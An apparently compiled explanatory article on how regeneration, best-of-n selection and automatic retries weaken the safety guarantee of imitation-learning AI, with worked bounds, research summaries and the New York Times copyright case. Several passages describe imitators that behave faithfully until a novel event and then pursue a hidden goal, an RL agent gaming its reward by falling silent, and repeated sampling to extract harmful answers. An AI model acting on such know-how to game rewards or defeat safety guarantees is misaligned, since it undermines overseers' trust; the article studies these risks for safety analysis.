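# How regeneration, prompt search and automatic retries change the safety guarantee of an AI that imitates humans

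## What an imitator's guarantee says, and what it leaves out

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from examples of behaviour. The demonstrator is the person, or the body of human behaviour, that supplies the examples. The imitator is the trained model, which should produce outputs with the same probabilities as the demonstrator in the same situation. Large language models start out as imitators, since they first learn to predict text that people wrote. The approach appeals to safety researchers because a good imitator is unlikely to do anything the demonstrator would be unlikely to do, and nobody has to write a list of forbidden acts.

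Suppose a pharmacist answers questions by email. When a patient asks whether he can double his dose of a painkiller, she says no, except that once in a million answers, when tired or distracted, she would say it is fine. A model that imitates her exactly makes the same mistake at the same rate. The patient asks the model and regenerates the answer until he gets one he likes, then acts on it and ignores the others.

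Each press of the button is a sampling call, meaning one request to the model that returns one randomly drawn output. The answer the patient keeps is the delivered output. He is the chooser here, though a numerical score, a test suite or a second model can fill the same role. The "one in a million" figure holds for each sampling call but not for the delivered output, whose odds also depend on how often he pressed the button and what he was hoping to read.

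### The imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved the strongest formal guarantee of this kind. Earlier theory assumed a world that restarts, which undoes any mistakes. Their imitator learns while acting in a world that never resets.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight for how plausible it is before any evidence. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A candidate counts as a leading model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer picks. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. When the leading models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator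 hands the decision to the demonstrator with the leftover probability. For example, suppose there are two possible actions and two leading models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator then takes the first action with probability 60%, takes the second with probability 10%, and hands the decision to the demonstrator with probability 30%.

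The paper's toy example is a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and the imitator considers about half a million candidate models of her taste. At one point the leading models gave one recommendation probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the recommendations it had to make, and no client quit.

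The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns it. If the true model of the demonstrator is among them, that probability cannot exceed the true one, so the imitator acting alone takes no action more often than the demonstrator would. The demonstrator may also take the action when asked for help, so if θ is the probability of asking, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. If a whole answer counts as one action, an answer the pharmacist would give one time in a million has a probability of at most two in a million.

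Over a long run these factors multiply, which is where Theorem 5 comes in. It concerns any event, however bad, that might occur in the first t steps. Let p be the event's probability if the demonstrator acted throughout, and q the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays among the leading ones. The proof establishes that

q · exp(−(t²s / q)^(1/3)) ≤ p, with s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

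where |A| is the number of available actions and w is the prior weight of the true model. The published theorem is a slightly looser version of this, solved for q. In words: an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

The word "extremely" matters because the bound is polylogarithmic, meaning that the cap on q shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of 1/p. Squaring an already tiny p divides the cap by about eight. With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 1/20 and a single step, the inequality rules out nothing until p falls below about 10⁻⁴³, and it keeps q under 1% only once p is below about 10⁻²⁰¹, which is no help in the pharmacist's case. The bound is loose because the limit on requests for help holds only on average, and a rare bad event might be a run in which the imitator keeps asking for far longer than usual.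 Multiplying the one-step factors, none of which exceeds 2, gives a cap of 2^t · p. With the same settings, this cap is tighter than Theorem 5's on every run shorter than about 2.9 million steps. So for one answer or a short exchange, the one-step factor gives the more useful guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't cover every run. By Theorem 2 of the paper, the true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 90% in the example just given. In runs where it drops out, nothing limits the imitator's behaviour. To make the chance of such a run at most one in a million, a designer must set α a million times smaller than w. Since s grows with the cube of 1/α, this makes the bound in Theorem 5 far looser.

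The guarantee is also one-sided. It limits how much more often the imitator does something than the human would, but not how much less often it does something rare. If the pharmacist spots an obscure drug interaction in one answer out of a thousand, an imitator that never spots it still satisfies Theorem 5. For safety, the upper limit is the right one to have, but it means the theorem protects a patient from the pharmacist's unlikely mistakes without guaranteeing that the imitator will ever catch the rare problems she sometimes does.

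### What the theorem assumes

One assumption, called realizability, is that the true demonstrator is on the list of candidates. The list can be very large, such as all programs that run in linear time, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. But Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ from the person. They also have no general advice on estimating w, which the designer needs to choose α.

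When the paper's first author announced the result on a forum for alignment researchers (michaelcohen, 2021, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*), the hardest questions were about the size of w. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked about bad candidates that predict the demonstrator faithfully until a moment they choose. He thought it quite possible that such candidates outweigh the true model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and a number of requests for help proportional to that factor is hopeless. Cohen replied that ordinary observations would rule out at least half of the heavier candidates at a time, at least early on, so the number of requests would grow with the logarithm of the factor. Christiano answered that a competent bad candidate makes almost no ordinary mistakes, and that if the argument depends on this halving, the halving is what needs to be proved. Cohen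 agreed that it might be hard to formalize except as a further assumption. Christiano seems to be right about the theorem as it stands, because the paper describes its bound on requests as effectively growing with the fourth power of 1/w and lists this as a weakness.

The other assumption is fairness. The environment must react to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator took it, and the demonstrator must not behave differently because of who took the earlier actions. A user violates this assumption if they would accept a person's first answer but make a machine try again and again.

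Later theory suggests that any such result requires asking for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, showed that in general an algorithm either keeps querying its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives an algorithm that queries its mentor at a rate falling towards zero, but it needs extra assumptions, including that what the learner knows about one situation carries over to similar ones.

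### What language models have instead

No such theorem covers today's language models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, called the help-seeking imitator intractable and noted that nobody trains state-of-the-art language models that way. An ordinary imitator never abstains, so in an unfamiliar situation it has to leave some probability on acts the demonstrator would never commit, because its data do not rule them out.

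Ordinary training mostly penalizes the wrong kind of error. It reduces the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, which is the average, over what people write, of the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the demonstrator to its probability under the model. This heavily penalizes a model that gives too little probability to something people do write, but barely penalizes one that gives a little probability to something they never write. Suppose a more careful pharmacist would never approve the double dose, and the model approves it once in a million answers. The divergence is then only about a millionth of a nat (the unit used with natural logarithms), even though her rate is zero and no finite multiple of it reaches the model's.

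An experiment in the same paper suggests how far an imitator's rate for a behaviour can be from the human rate. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise a score, on an agent that played a teacher in a chat. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and over the whole conversation it had to stay within a KL divergence of 10 nats from Mixtral, a language model trained purely to predict text. Nearly all of the agent's divergence came from falling silent, which was moderately successful because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. Ten nats corresponds to odds of roughly one in 22,000, and the researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. They did not count transcripts, but their guess is reasonable, and if it is right, the rate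 of this behaviour in Mixtral, the imitator, was well above the human rate.

Commercial models are even further from pure imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, so calling them imitators is an idealisation.

Developers publish an estimated rate instead of a theorem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful single-message requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It did so 94.67% (± 0.73) of the time through the programming interface with no system prompt, and 99.53% (± 0.08) of the time on the claude.ai website, where standing instructions precede the conversation. (Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) These are not failure rates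 for everyday use, because the grading was deliberately strict and the test left out the extra safeguards that run in production. The test also didn't compare the model with a person. Each figure is an average over prompts, so a failure rate of about one in 200 could mean that every prompt fails once in 200 calls, or that one prompt in 200 fails every time. A test that draws one answer per prompt cannot distinguish these cases. Regenerating enough times would probably produce a failure on any prompt in the first case, but would make no difference in the second.

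Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) observed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety evaluations usually draw only one or a few outputs per input. To see what this misses, they put 313 plainly harmful requests, with no trick wording, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it produced its single most predictable answer. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests yielded at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The exact percentages should be read with some caution, because an automated judge scored the answers, and one misjudgement among 10,000 is enough to count a request as harmful. Still, such errors could explain the whole gap only if the judge were very poor.

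### Who can see the selection

Selection happens between the sampling call and the delivered output in three ways. Users regenerate answers until they like one. Prompt optimizers try many wordings and keep those that score best, which selects the situation in which the model imitates a human. Scaffolds (the software that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools and decides when to stop) retry a task until some check passes.

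By default, nobody involved sees all of this. The provider sees the calls. OpenAI, for instance, monitors all tool-using activity in its external deployment of Astra for signs of misaligned behaviour. But a provider can't directly see which of five answers a user pasted into an email, or whether a script on someone else's computer discarded four of them. The scaffold records its own retries only if its developer set it up to. The user knows which answer he chose and, in a chat window, roughly how often he tried, but he may know neither when an agent hands him finished work. Even an attentive reader of the output can miss what produced it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test of long tasks in which Claude Fable 5 handed over to another model partway through, and the switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response.

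Evaluators are usually in the weakest position to account for repeated tries, because they mostly score single calls or single conversations that they set up themselves. One of OpenAI's jailbreak tests is an exception. Simulated attackers get n attempts and adjust their approach to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. But the evaluator sets n, whereas the patient with the painkiller has no fixed limit and doesn't report their attempts to anyone.

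## How much choosing among independent tries can change the odds

Suppose the patient with the painkiller draws n answers and keeps one. Each press of the button is an independent retry, meaning a new attempt from the same prompt with no trace of the earlier attempts. Let p be the probability that a single answer to his question approves the double dose. He can keep an approval only if at least one of the n answers is an approval. So whatever he hopes to read, the probability that the delivered output approves the dose is at most

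1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np.

If each try has a one-in-a-million chance p of producing a given output, the chance of getting it at least once is at most five in a million with five tries and about one in a thousand with a thousand tries. The simpler limit np stops being useful as the number of tries n approaches 1/p. At a million tries, np equals 100%, while the exact expression, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is about 63%. A patient who wants an approval and keeps the first one he sees has exactly that chance of getting one, so no smaller limit can hold for every chooser.

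The limit np holds even when the attempts aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But every attempt must have the same p, which stops being true when a retry's prompt contains the earlier failures.

The argument works for any output, not only a harmful one. The density ratio of an output is how many times more probable it is under one distribution than under another. The selection factor is the largest density ratio between the distribution of the delivered output and that of a single sampling call. With n tries, the selection factor is at most n. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, proved this for any rule for choosing among the n samples, so the bound holds whether a person, a formula or a second model chooses.

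A chooser can also achieve most of the change that the number of tries allows. In rejection sampling, a method from 1951, the chooser picks a target distribution whose density ratio to the model is at most M, and accepts each output with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M. Accepted outputs then follow the target exactly, and the chance that n tries yield no accepted output is at most e^(−n/M). With 1,000 tries, a chooser can therefore imitate any distribution with density ratios up to about 217 and fail at most 1% of the time. Someone with enough tries and a clear criterion can make a model's selected outputs look like those of a noticeably different model without changing its weights.

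The same limit applies to good answers. If one in a thousand of the model's answers identifies an obscure drug interaction, ten tries raise the chance of getting such an answer to 1% at most. An output with probability zero stays at zero no matter how many tries are made. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a paper on selecting among a model's answers, treats selection as effective only if the model already gives the good answers a non-negligible probability.

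### Retrying until an answer passes

Software often has no fixed number of tries. It draws an answer, checks it, and draws again if the check fails. Let a be the acceptance rate, the probability that a single attempt passes. The software delivers a particular passing output y if y comes up on the first attempt, or if the first attempt fails and y comes up on the second, and so on. If the model gives y probability π(y), the total is

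π(y) · [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = π(y)/a.

So the delivered distribution is the original one restricted to the outputs that pass, with each probability divided by a, the probability that a single try passes. The selection factor is therefore 1/a. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this distribution and notes that the process takes 1/a tries on average.

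The same bound appeared earlier in work on limiting how hard an AI optimizes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2015 announcement *New paper* describes Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which picks at random from the top 10% of the actions in some trusted distribution. Its expected cost is at most ten times that of an action drawn from the trusted distribution. Picking from the top 10% amounts to retrying with an acceptance rate a of 0.1, which gives the same factor of 1/a = 10.

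Most real software gives up eventually. With a cap of n tries, the sum above stops after n terms and the factor becomes

(1 − (1 − a)^n) / a.

The factor is at most n, because none of its n terms exceeds one, and at most 1/a, because its numerator is at most one. With a cap of five tries, the factor is 1.94 if half of all attempts pass and 4.90 if only 1% pass. The ceiling always equals the average number of tries per request, whether the system makes a fixed n tries, retries until one passes (1/a tries on average), or retries up to a cap.

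A cap on tries protects less than it seems to, though. With a 1% acceptance rate and five tries, the software delivers nothing for 95% of requests. The factor of 4.90 applies to the chance that a request ends in a particular harmful output, but among delivered outputs the factor is still 1/a, or 100. Two developers could report failure rates twenty times apart for the same software if one divides by requests and the other by deliveries.

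### Keeping the highest-scoring answer

In best-of-n, the chooser draws n outputs and keeps the one it ranks highest. Let F(y) be the probability that a single output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner is y if all n outputs score no higher than y, but not all of them score strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, as Beirami and colleagues assume, the probability of delivering y is therefore

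F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

The probability of y in a single call is F(y) − F⁻(y). Dividing the probability that y is selected, F^n − (F⁻)^n, by this gives the density ratio, F^(n−1) + F^(n−2)·F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(n−1). Each of the n terms is at most one, so the ratio is again at most n.

For long texts, where any exact wording is very improbable, F and F⁻ are almost equal and the ratio is close to n·F^(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives an idealised case in which this formula is exact. With n = 10, the very best answers become ten times as probable, answers at the 90th percentile of the score become 3.9 times as probable, and median answers become about fifty times less probable. Answers above the 77th percentile become more probable and those below it less probable. With n = 1,000, the threshold rises to the 99.3rd percentile, so less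 than 1% of the model's output becomes more common.

Researchers usually summarise this shift as a KL divergence, here the average over delivered outputs of the logarithm of the density ratio. For best-of-n, many papers had used the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n

as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs and a chooser that prefers one of them. After n tries, the unwanted output survives with probability 1/2^n, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The gap matters for prompts with few plausible answers. On "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. For long, varied answers it is nearly exact.

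Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved the same upper bound even when some outputs share a score. Mroueh also found that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, each has a different score, and the distribution of scores has no gaps or jumps.

### Why a small KL divergence can mislead

For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats. For rare events, this modest-looking figure is very weak evidence that the delivered answers stay close to the model's ordinary ones.

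Take an event with probability p = 10⁻⁹ in a single call, and ask how high its probability q could rise if the only thing known is that the KL divergence is at most 5.9 nats. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the formula needed, which follows from the fact that merging outputs into two groups can't increase the divergence:

KL ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Setting the right-hand side to 5.9 and solving gives q of about 31.5%, so a system could do something with one-in-a-billion odds in nearly a third of its outputs, behave normally in the rest, and stay within the limit. This is possible because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the system's outputs. The event's density ratio is about 315 million, but the logarithm of that is only 19.6, and it applies to fewer than a third of the outputs.

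Best-of-1,000 can't raise the event's probability to 31.5%, because its selection factor is at most 1,000, which keeps the probability below 10⁻⁶. Reaching 31.5% by retrying would take about 380 million tries. The KL figure for best-of-n is correct, but it omits the limit on the selection factor, which is what matters for safety.

Rényi divergences fill in the range between the two measures. They have an order, α. At order 1, the Rényi divergence is the KL divergence. As α grows, the largest density ratios count for more, and in the limit only the single largest one counts. Mroueh bounds the Rényi divergence of best-of-n by

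log(n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1),

which tends to log n as α grows. A Rényi divergence of D limits the event's probability to (p · e^D)^((α−1)/α). For best-of-1,000 and the one-in-a-billion event, this works out as follows.

| Measure | Bound for n = 1,000 (nats) | Highest probability it permits |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5.91 | 31.5% |
| Rényi, order 2 | 6.22 | 0.07% |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.65 | 0.0003% |
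| Logarithm of the selection factor | 6.91 | 0.0001% |

The numbers in the middle column differ by one nat, and those on the right by a factor of more than 300,000.

The contrast with a KL limit is greater for average harm. If no outcome has negative harm, choosing among n tries raises average harm at most n-fold. A KL limit gives no such bound when harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in this case, a distribution can have arbitrarily high average harm and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original distribution. Their construction raises the probability of harm above a threshold t to c/t. This increases the average by about c however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

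This matters most where a KL limit is the only protection. Reinforcement learning of language models often penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, but it doesn't select from n samples, so nothing caps the density ratio at n.

### How much of the bound a chooser uses

All these ceilings describe the worst chooser. For retries until a check passes, the actual multiplier of an event follows from Bayes' rule:

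(probability that the event's outputs pass) / (probability that any output passes).

If outputs in the event pass the check as often as outputs in general, the multiplier is one, however many tries it takes. If they pass less often, the multiplier falls below one, and selection makes the event rarer than in a single call. For example, a filter that catches 90% of harmful answers and passes nearly all harmless ones cuts the harmful rate about tenfold. The multiplier reaches 1/a only if every output in the event passes.

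The multiplier can be large even when the person choosing doesn't want the event, as long as the event is correlated with something he does want. Suppose the patient wants only a short answer without warnings, not permission to double his dose. He gets such an answer in 2% of tries, and he regenerates until one appears. A mistaken approval is nearly always short and free of warnings, because an answer that listed the risks would be unlikely to approve the double dose. The multiplier is then close to 50, so a one-in-a-million mistake becomes about one in 20,000.

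In best-of-n, how much an event's probability changes depends on how its outputs score. With ten tries, the probability stays the same if those outputs are spread evenly over all scores. It becomes 6.5 times as high if they are spread evenly over the top tenth, and falls almost to zero if they are all in the lower half.

A high score correlates almost by definition with the score's own error, since outputs it overrates rise in the ranking. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measured a score's quality by its average squared error on single calls. By the n bound, that average can be up to n times larger on delivered answers, and they proved that the resulting loss of quality can grow with the square root of n. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, more tries first raised the share of correct answers and later lowered it, while the score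 of the chosen answer kept rising.

Designers can limit the factor without limiting the number of tries. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of a thousand answers has a factor of about ten, not a thousand. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that weights answers in proportion to how far their score exceeds a threshold. The designer picks a setting in advance that roughly caps the density ratio, and drawing more answers doesn't raise the cap. Their method kept its accuracy as the number of answers grew. The drawback is that the chooser sometimes passes over its highest-ranked answer, which few people pressing a regenerate button would accept.

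### Is the number of tries small enough to ignore?

Choosing among tries matters little when one person picks a single answer by hand, because the number of tries is small. Beirami and colleagues remark that they are generally interested in fewer than 1,000 tries, and most users stop far earlier. Five tries raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most five in a million, and a sound safety argument should tolerate that increase.

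A chooser who cares about quality also has a reason to stop early when the scores are imperfect. But Huang and colleagues point out that the best stopping point may be impossible to know in practice, especially for each prompt.

The objection is weaker for software with several layers, because the layers' selection factors multiply. Suppose a model provider silently draws 16 answers and shows the best, an agent calls that service up to ten times per task, and a user asks the agent for five versions. The final output is then one of up to 800, so the bound on its selection factor is 800, even though no single layer contributes more than 16.

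Selection at every step of a long task compounds even faster. An agent that takes 20 steps and keeps the best of four candidates at each makes only 80 calls, but the density ratio of the complete run can reach 4^20, about a trillion. Suppose a plan is harmful only if all 20 steps lean the same way, and each does so independently with probability 10%. Without selection, the probability of the plan is 10⁻²⁰. If the chooser happens to favour candidates that lean that way, the probability rises to 34% per step and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole plan, which is still tiny but some 50 billion times larger. Selection also compounds within a single answer when software applies best-of-n to blocks of text in turn. Beirami and colleagues note that this blockwise version generally achieves a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with a tenfold smaller n, so a small n there does not imply weak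 selection.

### The factor multiplies the model's errors

So far we have compared the delivered output with a single call to the model, but people want a guarantee relative to a person. If the person does something with probability h, and the model does it with probability r · h in a single call, then choosing among n tries delivers it with probability at most n · r · h.

For the help-seeking imitator, r is at most 2 for one answer as long as the true model of the demonstrator stays among the leading candidates. A thousand tries could then raise the chance of the pharmacist's mistake from one in a million to as high as two in a thousand.

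An ordinary language model has no known limit on r, and r is likely to be worst for rare events, where training data are sparsest. The careful pharmacist would never approve the double dose, however many times she answered. Her imitator approves it once in a million answers, so choosing among a thousand tries can produce an approval with a probability of up to 0.1%. The selection factor is still 1,000, but here the probability it multiplies comes entirely from learning error.

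Cohen and colleagues showed that the delivered output can be close to the model in KL divergence, and the model close to the person, without the output being close to the person, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. In their proof, the trusted person never takes some action, while the imitator and the final system both take it with a positive probability of at most ε/2. The final system is at distance zero from the imitator, and the person is within ε of the imitator. Yet the divergence from the final system to the person is infinite, because the system sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

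Their main theorem suggests that such errors are systematic and not just bad luck. It applies to an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with short programs. For each model, the imitator also considers a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues a given goal. If describing the event and the goal takes Δ extra bits of program, the twin's prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Both models fit all past observations equally well, so once the event occurs, the imitator must give the twins' behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), even if the real person would never behave that way. A chooser that wants exactly this behaviour would accept each try with that probability, so with Δ = 20 it would need about a million independent tries on average.

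More data helps very little. It makes the simplest event that hasn't happened yet more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem gives us reason to suspect that more data would help them little too, but not enough to predict it.

The experiment with the silent teacher supports part of the argument. With a KL budget of 20 nats instead of 10, the agent could switch to saying nothing. Most of the KL divergence from staying silent came in the first few replies. Further silence added almost none, because a text predictor assigns a high probability to another empty reply after several in a row. In longer conversations, the 20-nat agents were silent in a larger share of their turns, although the divergence per word was lower. When GPT-3.5-turbo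 compared transcripts, it chose the unmodified model's teacher over the 20-nat agents' about 89% of the time.

Retrying until an output is accepted uses log(1/a) nats, where a is the probability that each try is accepted, so 20 nats corresponds to about 485 million independent tries on average. A person pressing a regenerate button will not reach 20 nats, but a training process can.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring closeness from the help-seeking imitator instead, if someone finds a tractable version of it. While the true model is among its leading candidates, the imitator's probabilities are no higher than the person's, so a system within a given divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the person. The same inequality helps with independent retries, because n times the imitator's probability is at most n times the person's.

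## Users who regenerate: an unknown number of tries and an unknown criterion

A user regenerates, in the strict sense, when he asks for a new answer to exactly the same conversation. The software removes the old answer from the model's input and samples again, so each retry is independent and the np limit applies. But nobody else knows in advance how many times he will retry or what he is looking for.

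The calculation is different for other ways of trying again. If the user types "try again", the rejected answer stays in the conversation, so the model is answering a new prompt and p may change. Rephrasing the question also changes the prompt, as does a correction like "you left out my age", which gives the model information it lacked. When many people each ask once, nobody is selecting among answers. If a million patients ask about the double dose, on average one of them reads an approval, but each patient's risk is still one in a million. If someone then collects the answers and posts the most alarming one online, that answer has been selected from a million, even though no patient regenerated theirs.

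### How often people ask again

The public evidence consists mostly of typed messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat-1M, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Users repeated a request without adding anything in 4.77% of messages, or about one for every six opening requests. In another 26.51%, they tried again with feedback or a revised request, and such messages made up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

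Even 4.77% probably overstates how often people wanted a replacement. In one published example, a user asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for another 20, and may have wanted all 60.

Automatic sorting is also error-prone. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4o-mini's. With only three categories (praise, complaints and everything else), the labels agreed 55% of the time. Jin and colleagues used a stronger model and different categories, so their error rate may be lower, but their percentages are rough. The hand labels do confirm that people often ask again. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback on the first answer, and praise was rare.

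People seldom seem to be trying to get past a refusal. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both WildChat and LMSYS, a collection of chats from a website where people compare models. Refusals were also about as common before complaints as before other messages. Newer data from a design assistant are consistent with this. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that chat users reformulated at a rate of 44.4%, compared with 33.1% for people searching a gallery, mostly because they had seen the result and wanted it changed ("make it bluer"). If people press the regenerate button for the same reasons, most of them are selecting for quality or style.

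But none of these figures measures how often users press the button, and no public figure for the major chat assistants seems to exist. The closest data come from Chai, an app where people talk to fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) defined a "retry rate", the share of the app's replies that users regenerated at least once. They reported how much the rate fell after various changes, but not the rate itself. They also released 50 million partial conversations, labelled by whether the user asked for a new reply, so anyone could calculate a rate for that app. That rate would still count a reply regenerated fifty times the same as one regenerated once.

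Chai's users were also choosing from more replies than they saw. In most of the experiments, the system drew four replies and showed the one that a scoring model ranked highest. If each regeneration repeated this, then when a user looked at three replies and kept one, that reply was selected from twelve.

### Three tries and three hundred

Suppose a shop manager wants a kind reply to an angry customer. She generates three drafts and sends the warmest. One draft in 10,000 promises a refund that the shop doesn't offer. If the promise has nothing to do with warmth, her risk of sending it is still one in 10,000. If drafts with the promise are always the warmest, the risk is almost three in 10,000.

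Another user wants a particular passage, which the model produces in one answer out of 10,000. He draws 300 answers, which gives him a 2.96% chance of getting the passage, about 296 times the chance in a single call. The selection factor is at most 300 for him and 3 for her, although both users pressed the same button.

If the passage turns up on the 300th try, the best estimate of p from this evidence alone is one in 300. If it turns up on the first try, p is probably much higher. A screenshot looks the same in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the number of tries can conclude only that p isn't zero.

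The number of tries isn't enough to determine the risk either. If a user generates 300 birthday poems and keeps the funniest, the upper limit is still a 300-fold increase in the chance of a dangerous answer, but his selection probably doesn't increase that chance at all. A provider could count how many times he regenerates, but it would have to guess his criterion for choosing.

### GPT-2's handpicked samples

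OpenAI announced its model GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It printed samples of the model's writing and noted that "it takes a few tries to get a good sample". About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, so keeping the first reasonable one has a selection factor of about 2. The model could perform poorly on technical topics, which means a higher factor, but OpenAI gave no number.

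OpenAI added in a footnote that its staff had chosen the printed samples by hand, which it called "meta-cherry-picking", though it believed the samples were not too unrepresentative. The factor of 2 doesn't account for this further round of selection. In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each model and setting, so researchers no longer had to judge GPT-2 by hand-picked samples.

### Copied passages in court

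In a lawsuit, the two sides have opposite reasons to care how many tries an output took. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, and Exhibit J of its complaint shows ChatGPT outputs that copied the newspaper's articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had used "deceptive prompts" to get them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI claims the Times cheated to get ChatGPT to regurgitate articles*. The sides were still arguing about how the exhibit was produced two years later, when OpenAI asked the court to order the plaintiffs to hand over the prompts and outputs behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

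OpenAI argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that outputs which take such effort reveal little about the product people use. Its expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and none in 68,000 outputs to prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles. The publishers' experts did extract text, but by OpenAI's account they needed over 250 million prompts, some non-public models and special settings, and still got only partial copies of less than 2.6% of the articles.

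The publishers allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles verbatim or summarizes them closely. An argument about what the model has stored depends on whether the text can come out at all, even if it rarely does in everyday chats. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed part of the case to proceed. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he held that the publishers' examples, together with widely publicized incidents, made it plausible that users were infringing copyright. He did not decide whether anyone had infringed.

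The np limit helps to separate what a model has learned from how often users will see it. The longest verbatim copy that OpenAI's memorandum mentions is 43 words. If a model had never learned that passage and had four equally plausible words to choose from at each point, its chance of writing the passage would be 4⁻⁴³, or about 10⁻²⁶. By the np limit, 250 million tries would raise this to at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Repeated tries alone therefore can't explain a long exact copy. Unless the passage consists of stock phrases or the prompt supplied the words, the model must have learned it. The publishers are right that such a passage is strong evidence about the model, even after very many attempts, though OpenAI is also right that it is poor evidence about how often anyone will see one.

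OpenAI's counts also have gaps. The figure of 24 in 20 million is an average over conversations about everything, and most of those users presumably weren't after a news article. Zero in 68,000 is more relevant but still compatible with a true rate of about one in 23,000, which would give a 1.3% chance of at least one success in 300 tries. The 250 million prompts involve less persistence than it seems. The publishers assert 10.8 million works, so if their experts' prompts covered all the works of the publishers they were testing for, the average could be as low as 23 prompts per article.

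More data may show a different rate. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of withholding evidence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026).

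The court has not yet settled the dispute. In September 2026, all the parties argued for summary judgment, which would decide the main questions without a trial (Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) has an overview). The publishers were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

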